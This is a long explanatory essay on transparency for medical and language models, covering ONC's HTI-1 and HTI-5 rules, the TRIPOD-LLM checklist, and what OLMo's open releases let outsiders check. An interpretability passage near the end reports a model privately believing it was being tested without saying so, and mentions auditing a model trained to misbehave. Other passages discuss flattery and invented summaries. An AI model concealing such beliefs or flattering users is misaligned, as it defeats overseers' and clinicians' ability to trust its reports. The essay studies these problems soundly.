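While researchers were testing the sepsis model, the US government tried to give hospitals more information about such tools in advance. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies electronic records software. Certification is formally voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In January 2024, ONC published a rule called HTI-1. From the start of 2025, the rule required certified software with a predictive tool to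 give users access to 31 "source attributes".

The attributes include who developed and funded the tool, its intended users and uses, its known risks, its training data, and how the developer tested it and will maintain it. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), a plain-language description had to be available on screen or through a link. HTI-1 also required developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

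The rule could also cover generative models. Its definition of a predictive tool included software that learns from training data and produces a recommendation or an analysis, which a language model can do. When ONC later proposed dropping the attributes, in the Federal Register (2025), it described them as information about "a predictive or generative AI application". However, the rule applied only to tools in certified records software, so a doctor who consulted a chatbot on a phone would not have seen any attributes for it.

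Two of the attributes, the developer's name and the funding source, would not have shown hospitals how accurate the first Epic Sepsis Model was. The performance entry could truthfully have listed a range of 0.76 to 0.83, which would have made the model look better than it was at Michigan. A note that these figures relied on billing codes would have been more useful, because a careful reader could then have asked for a test with a clinical definition of sepsis.

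Readers could learn even less from the attributes about the accuracy of a language model that summarises patients' records. A vendor could describe the training data and intended use accurately whether the model invents a diagnosis in one summary in ten or one in ten thousand. A measured error rate would help, provided the vendor explained what counted as an error and which records it had used for the measurement.

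### Whether anyone read the attributes

In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove the attributes and the risk management requirement. It argued that they burdened developers and hindered innovation, and that removing them would comply with a presidential order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Developers had also complained that certified software faced strict requirements that similar products from other technology companies did not.

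ONC said it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified any attribute. Developers reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes. ONC had predicted that better information would lead hospitals to choose more sensitive sepsis models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now found no evidence of such benefits.

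This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the attributes had been available for less than a year and hospitals do not normally publish records of which help pages their staff open. For another software function, the same proposal cites developers' reports that Epic customers had reconciled 66 million medications, but gives no usage count for the attributes. The lack of public evidence is consistent with nobody having read the attributes, but also with a few hospital committees having used them when choosing software. Clinicians probably did ignore them during care, because they were long technical descriptions attached to an alert.

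Most of those who commented on the attributes opposed removing them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Some argued that the real readers were not clinicians but the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label, and HealthLeaders quoted him calling them one of the most significant federal guardrails on AI in healthcare.

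ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It removed 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, but it still dropped the requirements for the attributes and risk management, which end on 28 December 2026. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports estimated savings of $1.55 billion from the entire rule, so this figure does not show what the attributes cost.

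ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. But Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. Hospitals that still want the attributes can require them in contracts with vendors, although a small hospital may have little bargaining power.

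A hospital can also repeat the Michigan test on a sepsis score using its own records. Testing a language model that summarises charts would take more work. The hospital has no record of which summaries were wrong, so clinicians would have to compare a sample of summaries with the original records and write down every error.

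## How TRIPOD-LLM rewrote a clinical checklist for language models

A hospital that checks a language model's summaries against the original charts also has to report its test so that others can judge it. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025), published in January 2025, provides a checklist for such reports. It extends TRIPOD+AI, has 19 main items and 50 subitems, and is the most direct attempt to apply medicine's reporting standards to language models. TRIPOD-LLM covers healthcare studies that develop, fine-tune, prompt or evaluate a language model, whether or not the model predicts anything about a patient. Like the earlier versions, it prescribes what to report and leaves the methods to the researchers.

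### A quick survey and a promise of revisions

Five people steered the project, including Gary Collins and Karel Moons, who had led the work on TRIPOD+AI. With an expert panel, they drew up 64 candidate items from the earlier TRIPOD checklists and other literature. In March and April 2024 they invited 56 people to rate the items in an anonymous survey, and 26 responded. Twenty of the 26 gave AI, clinical informatics or language processing as a main field, and 14 gave healthcare. The survey had only one round, which was much smaller than either of the two rounds for TRIPOD+AI. The panel settled the list at online meetings on 22 and 24 April, the first of which took place a day before the survey closed.

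Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge that the hurry may have limited the breadth of input and the degree of consensus. But they had a good reason to hurry, because a five-year process would probably have produced a checklist for models that were no longer used. TRIPOD+AI took almost five years from registration to publication, and its consensus meeting was about five months before the release of ChatGPT. The checklist was carefully prepared, but when it came out in April 2024 it did not mention prompts.

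The group made TRIPOD-LLM a living guideline. An expert panel is to meet every three months, after reading new literature and public comments, and may reword, merge, split or remove any entry. It can also call an extra review if the field changes suddenly. Researchers cite the version they used so that later readers can tell which entries applied. Gallifant and colleagues wrote the checklist for text-only models, but models that also read images were spreading quickly, so they already had a revision in mind.

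It is unclear how much the panel has revised the guideline. In July 2026, the EQUATOR Network's page *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* still listed only the original article, and the page's record was last updated two days after the article was published. The guideline's own website is supposed to hold the current version, so the panel may have made changes that the EQUATOR page doesn't show. However, the panel had planned to announce new versions through EQUATOR, and researchers who look there will find the 2025 text.

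### Different entries for different studies

TRIPOD-LLM sorts studies by research design and by task, because a team that trains a new model cannot report the same things as a hospital that tests an existing one. Its four designs are building a new model (or substantially fine-tuning an existing one), working on methods such as new ways of prompting, evaluating an existing model, and evaluating a model in use within a clinical workflow. The tasks include classifying text, answering questions at length, summarising documents, translating, holding a conversation and forecasting medical outcomes. A website filters the checklist by the design and task that researchers select.

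Fourteen main items and 32 subitems apply to every study, and the rest depend on the filter. For example, item 6e, which requires an explanation of any probability threshold, applies to a model that forecasts deaths in intensive care but not to one that drafts letters. Filtering out irrelevant items is better than making researchers mark each one "not applicable".

The sorting has some flaws, and Gallifant and colleagues call their categories imperfect. Item 1 still requires every study to name "the outcome to be predicted" in its title, although a translation study has no such outcome. Item 7a, on measures of quality such as accuracy and the types of error, applies to five tasks, but not to conversation. It therefore applies to a chatbot study only if the researchers also classify the study as question answering.

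### TRIPOD+AI and TRIPOD-LLM compared

| Subject | TRIPOD+AI | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Sources and dates (5a–b) | Sources for training, tuning and evaluation; dates of oldest and newest text (5a–c) |
| Intended use | Purpose, users, handling of poor inputs (3b, 27a–b) | The same, plus the level of autonomy and human oversight (3b, 19d–f) |
| Updating | Method and results (12f, 24) | Results (18) |
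| Predictors | Choice, definition and measurement (9a–c) | No entry |
| Treatments received | Details and handling (6c) | No entry |
| Sample size | Justification (10) | Numbers only, for patient data (16d) |
| Performance | Estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups (23a) | Results on pre-specified measures or from human evaluation (17) |
| Full model | Enough detail for others to make predictions (22) | No equivalent entry |
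| Protocol and registration | All studies (18c–d) | Only studies in healthcare settings (14c–d) |
| Identity of the model | Type of model (12c) | Name, version and last date of training (6a) |
| Prompts and settings | No entry | How the team designed prompts and generated text (6c, 9a–b) |
| Date of use | No entry | Date of inference for closed models (7c) |
| People who label or judge text | Qualifications and demographics of outcome assessors (8b) | Also their instructions and how far they agreed (7d, 8a–c) |
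| Computing power | No entry | Amount, or a proxy such as time or cost (12) |
| Alignment | No entry | Strategy, goals, data and people (6b, 11) |

The entries on data sources became more useful when the checklist was adapted for language models. Item 5c requires the dates of the oldest and newest text in the training and test data. If a team wrote its test questions after the newest training text, the model cannot have memorised them, so accurate dates can rule out memorisation as an explanation for a high score. They do not help show whether the model flatters its users.

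The updating entry suits language models less well. Under TRIPOD+AI, updating usually means recalibrating a model for the researchers' own patients, and only 4 of the 28 studies that Salama and colleagues reviewed reported doing so. With a commercial language model, the developer makes most of the changes, and the researchers may not know about them.

Some of the losses occur because a language model reads whatever text it receives and has no list of predictors to define. The prompt entries partly replace that list, because another team needs the exact prompt to repeat a study, just as it would need to know how nurses measured blood pressure. But a reader can also learn from a list of predictors what the model cannot use. For example, a patient's surname could not affect the result of the invented pneumonia equation, but it could affect a chart summariser's output whatever the prompt.

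Dropping the requirements for confidence intervals and a justified sample size is harder to defend. Suppose a hospital checks 20 of a model's summaries and finds no invented diagnosis. A model that invents a diagnosis in one summary out of ten would pass that check about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Yet the hospital could satisfy item 17 by reporting no errors in 20 summaries. Item 19b requires authors to discuss statistical uncertainty among the limitations, but they can do this in a sentence without calculating a confidence interval.

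Studies of ordinary prediction models also neglected some of these entries. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection*, a review of models for tears in the wall of the aorta, found that only 37.5% of studies defined their predictors and only 17.5% reported a sample-size calculation. Dropping the requirement for a sample-size calculation makes leaving it out less embarrassing for authors, but it doesn't help readers.

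The most serious omission from TRIPOD-LLM is item 22 of TRIPOD+AI, which covers the full model. That item's list of acceptable forms, from a formula to an API, reappears in item 7c of TRIPOD-LLM, but there it concerns how the researchers themselves obtained the model's output. No item in TRIPOD-LLM requires the developers of a new model to let anyone else run it. Item 14f covers the availability of code to reproduce the results, but "not available" is an acceptable answer, as it is for the data-sharing item in TRIPOD+AI.

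TRIPOD-LLM covers several facts that matter for language models but hardly at all for prediction equations. The simplest are the model's name and version. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (Unger, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers used two models to simplify 27 answers about kidney donation, aiming for text that a child of about 13 could read. GPT-4 succeeded with 96.3% of them and the free version of ChatGPT with 59.3%. If the report had named only "ChatGPT", readers could not have known which result to expect.

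The temperature setting controls how random a model's answers are, and the seed can make the random choices repeatable. The date of inference, the day the researchers ran the model, matters for closed models (those available only through the developer's service) because the developer may replace them without changing the name.

Automatic scores often measure how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, and Gallifant and colleagues warn that they may miss invented facts and omissions. For instance, "The patient has a history of heart failure" shares almost every word with "The patient has no history of heart failure". Item 7b therefore requires authors to explain how relevant their measure is to the model's actual use and, where applicable, how well it agrees with human judgement. Readers can then disregard a score that hardly correlates with doctors' ratings.

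### Honesty as a stated goal

Item 6b comes closest to covering alignment-relevant behaviour. It requires a description of how the developers built the model, including their alignment strategy and goals, such as "helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness". Gallifant and colleagues use "alignment" narrowly, to mean the stage of training in which the model learns from rankings of its answers.

Suppose a developer reports truthfully that it aimed for all three goals and used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A doctor then asks the model to summarise a scanned letter that the model cannot open. The model may reply that it cannot open the letter, or it may make up a summary. The developer's stated goals do not rule out either response, because the model's behaviour depends on which answers the training actually favoured.

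Goals can also conflict. Patients may prefer a confident answer to an honest admission that the chart does not contain the information. Readers cannot tell from a list of three goals which one the raters put first when they had to choose, so item 6b provides no useful information about honesty.

A developer's list of goals may still help a hospital decide what to test. If the list omits harmlessness, the hospital has a reason to test how the model responds to dangerous requests. A more precise goal would be more useful. If the goal is that the model should write "not recorded" when the chart contains no discharge date, a tester can check this by deleting the date from 50 charts. The tester still needs access to the model, and the evidence that the model meets the goal comes from the test rather than from the developer's list.

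Item 11 is more promising. If the developers used instruction tuning (a form of supervised fine-tuning) or alignment, it requires a report of the instructions, data and interface "used for evaluation" and the characteristics of the evaluators. The wording is vague, but it seems to mean the people who rated the model's answers. If their instructions were to prefer whichever answer a patient would find more reassuring, a reader would have good reason to suspect that the model's answers play down bad news. Like the fact that asthmatics with pneumonia usually went to intensive care, those instructions would point to a specific problem without showing how large it is.

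The value of item 11 depends on how much the developer releases. "Contractors compared 50,000 pairs of answers" arguably describes the data, but readers learn almost nothing from it about which answers the raters preferred. If the developer released the rated pairs, an outsider could count how often the raters chose an answer that agreed with a patient's mistaken belief. The outsider could then check a claim about the training, although the finished model might not behave as its raters preferred.

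Neither entry requires a result. Item 17 requires the team to report performance on measures it chose in advance, but those measures don't have to relate to the goals listed under 6b. A developer can comply with both items by naming honesty as a goal and reporting only the model's score on a medical exam. TRIPOD-LLM could fix this by requiring a measured result for every stated goal, along with the definition and sample used to measure it. The panel could add this requirement at one of its quarterly meetings.

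The entries also apply to relatively few studies. Items 6b and 11 are the only ones that TRIPOD-LLM restricts to studies that develop models or methods, so neither applies to a study that only evaluates a model. Most medical research on language models uses models that somebody else built. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 radiology studies and found only two that evaluated a model the researchers had developed themselves. Some of the others may count as methods studies, for example because they tried a new way of prompting, and the researchers would then have to describe a training process they had not carried out.

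Development entries work much better for a model with a narrow purpose. *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, a study reported under TRIPOD-LLM, describes a model called TRoB-1 that gives a preliminary judgement on whether a flaw in a clinical trial could have biased its results. The team trained the model on 4,321 assessment records and built a reference standard to test it. They measured its performance on almost the same task they trained it to do, so in this respect TRoB-1 is more like a sepsis score than a general assistant.

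### What a hospital could report about a closed model

According to a note beneath the checklist, researchers studying existing models should refer to whatever the original developers have published, or "state that this information is not available". Item 5a includes "unknown" among its examples of data sources.

A hospital might use a closed model's API to summarize 300 old charts and have two doctors check each summary. Items 6b and 11 do not apply because this is an evaluation. The hospital can fully describe its charts, how it selected and prepared them, and the prompt it wrote. It can give the dates of the runs, the doctors' qualifications and instructions, how often they agreed, and how many errors of each type they found. For computing power, it can report the time or cost.

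The hospital can answer other entries only as far as the developer allows. It can easily name the model, but may know the version only by the label that the API displays. Developers often publish a date after which the model has no knowledge of events. This helps the hospital report the date of the newest training text, but it may differ from the date when training ended. If the model comes as part of the hospital's records software, the vendor may also have written a system prompt that the hospital cannot see. The hospital would then, through no fault of its own, give an incomplete description of the prompt under item 6c.

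The hospital would probably have to write that no information is available on the training data's sources, contents, cleaning or oldest text, but it would still have complied with the checklist.

This compromise has some merit. Without the note, researchers testing a closed model could not comply, and hospitals most need tests of the models they are about to buy. Stating that the developer has not disclosed its data is also better than saying nothing. Other checklists make similar allowances. Under REFINE, for example, researchers report the number of parameters only "if available".

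But the note does not require the hospital to ask the developer for the missing information, so a developer loses nothing by withholding it. It also leaves the meaning of a blank uncertain. The last column of the checklist's fillable form, *The TRIPOD-LLM Statement*, is for page numbers. One research team entered page numbers and, in ten places, "N/A", which can mean "not applicable" or "not available". A reader would have to check the paper to find out which. The form also has an older or shorter wording of item 7a, which omits the published checklist's reference to the presence and types of errors.

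The hospital's own measurements would be the best evidence in its report of how accurate the model is likely to be in that setting, far better than any description of the training data. If 12 of the 300 summaries contained an invented diagnosis, the rate would be 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 7%. This estimate applies only to the model version, prompt and charts the hospital tested. The hospital could also test whether the model follows instructions by telling it to list every drug allergy and counting the summaries that left one out. Hospitals can report such a result under TRIPOD-LLM, but they don't have to.

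*The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, a recent paper, shows another limit of TRIPOD-LLM. It came with a completed checklist that matched each entry to a part of the paper. The same entries apply to both models, and researchers can complete them equally well for each. But readers can do much more to check the results for R1, because DeepSeek has released its weights, whereas Gemini 3 is available only for as long as Google offers it.

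### How much published studies report

Most of the evidence on adherence comes from papers that appeared before TRIPOD-LLM or soon after it, so it shows how much reporting needed to improve but is little help in judging the checklist's effect.

Unger and colleagues applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies of kidney medicine found in a search on 21 July 2024, four days before the checklist's first public release. Most of the studies explained their background and objectives adequately. Many described their data incompletely and left out details of the model and the prompts. Few shared code or discussed fairness or how the model would work in practice. In one study, 565 people rated ChatGPT's answers to questions about kidney transplants, but the paper did not specify which version of ChatGPT was used.

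Two larger reviews give figures for individual checklist items. Suh and colleagues combined items from TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLEAR-LLM, a shorter checklist for studies of language models' accuracy in healthcare. *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo and colleagues, 2025) applied only MI-CLEAR-LLM to 159 studies from the top tenth of medical journals.

| Information reported | 246 radiology studies | 159 studies in leading journals |
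|---|---|---|
| Name of the model | 100% | 100% |
| Version | 27.6% | 96.9% |
| Cutoff date of the training data | not assessed | 54.1% |
| Date of use | 35.8% | 50.9% |
| Full prompts | 41.1% | 49.1% |
| Number of attempts per question | 22.8% | 15.7% |
| Temperature or similar settings | 16.7% | not shown separately |
| Whether the test data were independent of training or prompt design | not assessed | 13.2% |

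The figures for the version seem to conflict, probably because Suh and colleagues required the *exact* version. They wanted to know which release of GPT-4 a study used, whereas "GPT-4" alone would probably have satisfied Ko and colleagues. The specialty does not explain the gap, because all 18 radiology studies in Ko and colleagues' sample reported the version. The stricter rule is more useful to readers, since a developer may issue several releases under one name.

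Researchers could have supplied most of the missing information without a developer's help, since they knew what they had typed, on which day and how many times. The secrecy of AI companies therefore does not explain the low reporting rates for prompts and attempts, and a checklist that journals enforced could raise those rates with little effort. Researchers cannot confirm by themselves that the test data were independent, however, because nobody outside the company can be sure what a closed model was trained on.

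Newer reviews are not much more encouraging. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined 229 studies that used language models to help with scientific literature reviews. They scored each item on an adapted version of another checklist from 0 for missing to 1 for complete. The average was 0.52, but details of the model scored 0.30 and information about the study protocol 0.12. The studies contained 440 separate tests, and for 99.8% of them researchers did not report fixing the test set before they began improving their prompts. Without that precaution, a team can tune its prompt to the same questions used for the final score. Nearly half of the tests came with a claim, usually a cautious one, that the model was ready for practical use.

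Suh and colleagues also compared reporting before and after TRIPOD-LLM's first release on 25 July 2024. The share of studies reporting the exact model version rose only slightly, from 26.6% to 28.7%, and the share with full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. The checklist can't fairly be blamed for these results. The review covered papers only up to the end of 2024, before the final version of TRIPOD-LLM appeared, and many of the later papers must have been submitted to journals before July.

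Some authors still seem not to know about TRIPOD-LLM. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a review from July 2026, found eight studies of chatbots that hold longer conversations with patients or their families. None published its prompts in full. Only one mentioned TRIPOD-LLM, and it was also the only one to report its system prompt as part of the chatbot's design.

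## What OLMo's open weights, data and code let a reader check

DeepSeek released the weights of R1 but not the text it used to train the model. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, publishes the weights, training data and code for its OLMo models, along with copies of each model saved during training. If a reader with access to all of these still cannot work out how an OLMo model will behave, there must be some reason other than secrecy.

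### What Ai2 publishes

The newest release in the family is Olmicro, five small models released on 30 November 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, all trained with the same recipe. Anyone can download the training data, the code, the evaluation results and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Ai2 also released the training logs and the internal state of the training algorithm, according to *Olmicro* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for PyTorch users.

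All five Olmicro models are base models, not assistants. Ai2 post-trained some of them in experiments on mathematics, but the release leaves out the resulting models and the post-training code, according to the forum summary. A reader who wants to study flattery or obedience therefore needs an older release, Olmo 3, released in November 2025, which includes assistants as well as base models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), its first training stage used about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic papers, computer code and other sources. Ai2 also published the post-training data, which consist of example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems for reinforcement learning.

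Most developers of open-weight models publish little beyond the final weights.

| Material | Typical open-weight release | Olmicro | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | Base models | Base models and assistants |
| Pre-training data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training code | No | For base models | For base models and assistants |
| Intermediate checkpoints | No | 1,707 | Yes |
| Training logs | No | Yes | Yes |

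Some developers do not even release the base model. Ettinger and colleagues give the example of Qwen 3 32B, one of Olmo 3's closest rivals. Outsiders cannot compare Qwen 3 32B with the model it was before post-training.

Some of Olmo 3's post-training examples are synthetic, meaning that a language model wrote them. A reader can inspect every example but may not be able to find out how that model's own training shaped what it wrote.

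### What the weights alone allow

The weights are enough for most outside testing. A tester can run a private copy with any system prompt, and the developer cannot see the questions. Another team can repeat the test years later on the same model.

With the weights, a tester can also calculate how likely the model was to give a different answer. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. Suppose a user insists that 17 × 6 is 104, and the model begins its reply with "You're right" once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who asks 100 times has a 90% chance of never seeing this. A tester with the weights can ask once and calculate the probability of those words. Some APIs also show probabilities, but their owners can withdraw that feature. This calculation covers only the wording the tester thought of, and a model can agree with a mistake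 in many other ways.

Anyone with the weights can also train the model further, so results from a careful test of the original may not hold for a modified copy that a company uses for customer service.

### What the data and code add

Testers often cannot explain a result from a model's weights alone. For example, researchers found that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems improved some open-weight models about as much when the rewards were unrelated to correctness as when they were given for correct answers. Ettinger and colleagues note that this can happen if the test questions were already in the training data, because the extra training then brings out answers the model has seen. Outsiders could not check this properly because the developers of the leading open-weight models had not released their data.

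For Olmo 3, Ai2 trained a separate group of models by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, after removing practice problems that overlapped with the earlier training text. Anyone can repeat the search for overlap to test the claim that the model had not seen the remaining problems before reinforcement learning.

The code and data also let others train the model again. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google engineers did this with the smaller base model, using Google's chips and software. They started from the same initial weights as Ai2. Their model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, stayed close to Ai2's published curve through about 5.9 trillion tokens, and the two models matched on held-out tests.

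At one point, the Google model seemed to outperform the original. Held-out tests showed that it was memorising text, and the engineers found a bug in the program that fed it the training data. They could fully explain the result using the open materials. Without Ai2's run for comparison, they might have taken the low loss for ordinary progress.

When the engineers stopped their rerun and resumed it from a checkpoint, it reproduced the logged loss exactly at every step. The rerun matched Ai2's run closely, but not bit for bit. The engineers repeated only the first two stages of training and had not yet run the post-training, so they had no second assistant to compare with the first for honesty.

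Few readers could afford to repeat the training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. It took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Olmicro is much cheaper to repeat. Ai2 trained the smallest of the five in about a day on one machine with eight chips.

### Finding out when a behaviour appeared

Researchers can use checkpoints to look for when in training a behaviour began. Ai2 saved most of the Olmicro checkpoints 1,000 training steps apart, and suggests using them to see when capabilities emerge or to compare training methods from the same starting point.

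With Olmo 3, a researcher could trace flattery to a stage of training. The assistants went through supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning. The researcher could ask the model from each stage 500 questions that contain a mistake. If it agreed with 5% of the mistakes after the first stage and 20% after the second, the pairs of answers would be the most likely cause. Ai2 has published the pairs, so the researcher could then count how often the preferred answer agrees with a mistaken user.

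The checkpoints would narrow the search for the cause but wouldn't prove it. Perhaps the pairs reward short answers, and the model's answers became shorter by leaving out corrections. To test this, the researcher could change the pairs, repeat that stage from the earlier checkpoint and ask the 500 questions again.

### Tracing an answer to its training text

Ai2 also offers a tool that searches the training data for the wording of an answer. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) applied it to the previous generation of models, OLMo 2. The largest of these was trained on 3.2 billion documents.

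The tool finds the longest passages in the answer that also occur word for word in the data. The search is fast because the developers have sorted the text in advance, much as a dictionary sorts words. Many of these passages are commonplace, so the tool multiplies the frequencies of the words in each passage and keeps the passages with the lowest results, which tend to be long or unusual. It keeps about 23 passages for an average answer of 458 tokens. It then fetches up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how well they match the whole conversation. The whole process takes about four and a half seconds.

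In one published example, OLMo solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. A player picks four numbers from one to ten, a lottery draws four, and the problem asks for the probability that all four match, given that at least two do. OLMo gave the number of possible draws as 10! / (4! × 6!) = 210. The tool found this calculation word for word in the post-training data, so the model did not need to do the arithmetic from scratch.

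The match explains only a little of what the model did. The same calculation appears in many textbooks, so the model might have written it without that document. The number 210 also cancels out of the solution, because 115 of the 210 possible draws match at least two numbers and one matches all four, which gives 1/115. The match does not show how the model selected the draws to count.

Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting a matching document as the cause of the answer. *Olmo 3*, Ai2's announcement of the later release, makes the stronger claim that users can trace the model's reasoning back to "the data and training decisions that produced" it. The warning fits the evidence better, since establishing a cause would require retraining the model without the document.

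Searching for exact wording also misses sources that the model has paraphrased. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on computer code in which the researchers had renamed variables. Each new name broke up a passage that would otherwise have matched. On passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool scored roughly 30 to 45 percentage points below another method on a measure of how high the true source ranked in the results.

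This limitation is serious for alignment-relevant behaviour. Liu and colleagues' three examples, a fact about a building, a phrase in a story and a line of arithmetic, all have recognisable wording. But a model could learn flattery from thousands of answers that each agree with the user in different words, and a search for the words of one flattering reply might find none of those answers.

### Why nobody can read the weights like coefficients

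A reader who has all of OLMo's weights still can't interpret one on its own, as they can the minus sign in front of asthma in the pneumonia equation. The researchers who built that equation decided in advance that one number would stand for asthma, but nobody assigns meanings to a language model's weights. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that these systems are "grown more than they are built". The effect of a single weight on an answer depends on many other weights and on the text the model is reading.

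Researchers have tried to divide the network into parts that each have a meaning. Single neurons, the network's simple computing units, may not be the right parts, because some seem to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A popular explanation, called superposition, is that a network with too few neurons stores several ideas in each. Many researchers therefore train a second model to separate the ideas.

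In December 2026, Anthropic's team explained why it has moved away from the goal of fully understanding models. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its product monitors on such translations, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The work has become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss something.

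*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to translate a language model's activations into words. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each stage of the model's calculation produces as it reads or writes. The researchers train one copy of the model to describe the activations in words and another to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Both copies receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original. A description that leaves out too much makes the reconstruction worse, so the descriptions become more informative over time.

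However, the training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the two copies could in principle settle on wording that helps the reconstruction but misleads a human reader. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the translations revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. In another experiment, automated investigators had to find what was wrong with a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Those with the translations did better than those without, and could succeed even without seeing the training data.

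This method needs a model's activations, which outsiders can get by running a model whose weights are public. The researchers have released trained translators for several popular open models. These tools show a user the model's activity in a particular conversation, whereas a prediction model's coefficient applies to every patient.

Some researchers are more optimistic about full understanding. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known confusing neurons. He blames ordinary, mostly fixable problems, such as the design of a widely studied early image model. He reports that at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret when the model has a better design but the same size and training data. He believes researchers can now understand most neurons even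 in models with trillions of parameters.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, a reader could look up what most neurons mean but would still have to work out what billions of connections do together when a user makes a mistake.

### Why the same recipe can produce different models

A reader who cannot interpret a model's weights may not be able to predict its behaviour from its data and code either, because the same data and code can produce models that behave differently. The initial weights and the order of the training examples are usually random, and a number called the random seed determines both.

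The pneumonia equation can show how random starting values affect a trained model. Suppose every asthmatic in the data went to intensive care and nobody else did. A model with one coefficient for asthma and another for intensive care can divide the −0.7 between them in any way without changing its prediction for any patient in the data. Training starts with random coefficients and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error. Since the two predictors always have the same value, each step changes both coefficients by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes from its random starting value.

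Here are two runs for the 70-year-old with low blood pressure and asthma, assuming that the rest of the equation comes out the same:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial coefficients (asthma, intensive care) | 0.2, −0.1 | −0.3, 0.3 |
| Final coefficients (asthma, intensive care) | −0.2, −0.5 | −0.65, −0.05 |
| Predicted risk in intensive care | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Predicted risk at home | 13.0% | 8.7% |

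Both runs use the same data and code. More patients from the same hospitals would not distinguish the models, because their predictions differ only for asthmatics at home. Anyone with the final coefficients could see the difference immediately.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but differ elsewhere. They found examples in several fields. In one example, models trained to detect eye disease in retinal photographs differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy was similar on photographs from camera types in the training data but varied more on photographs from a new type.

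Language models can differ much more. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of a small language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test questions. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on questions like whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the correct answer is no.

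Later work on pre-training is more reassuring. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 training runs of small base models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes. Training mostly went the same way whatever the seed, although a few runs were outliers. Google's engineers also ran the first 3.5% of the training from their own random initial weights and got almost the same loss as Ai2. This is a useful check on the software, but we would also expect a similar loss from two underspecified models that behave differently elsewhere.

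A reader could still reasonably rely on a published recipe to estimate a model's general ability. Ai2 fitted a trend line to the benchmark scores of its four smaller Olmicro models, and the line predicted the largest model's average score to within 0.3 points. Flattery and cheating are riskier to predict this way, because they may depend on situations that are rare in training and missing from the usual tests. None of these studies measured how much the seed affects such behaviour in a modern assistant. A researcher could find out by repeating Olmo 3's post-training with several seeds and giving each assistant the same 500 questions.

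If a developer also publishes the random seed, an exact rerun on the same equipment should produce the same weights. But Ai2 already offers OLMo's weights for download, so repeating the training would be an expensive way to get them. A rerun on other equipment can diverge from the original, as Google's rerun did.

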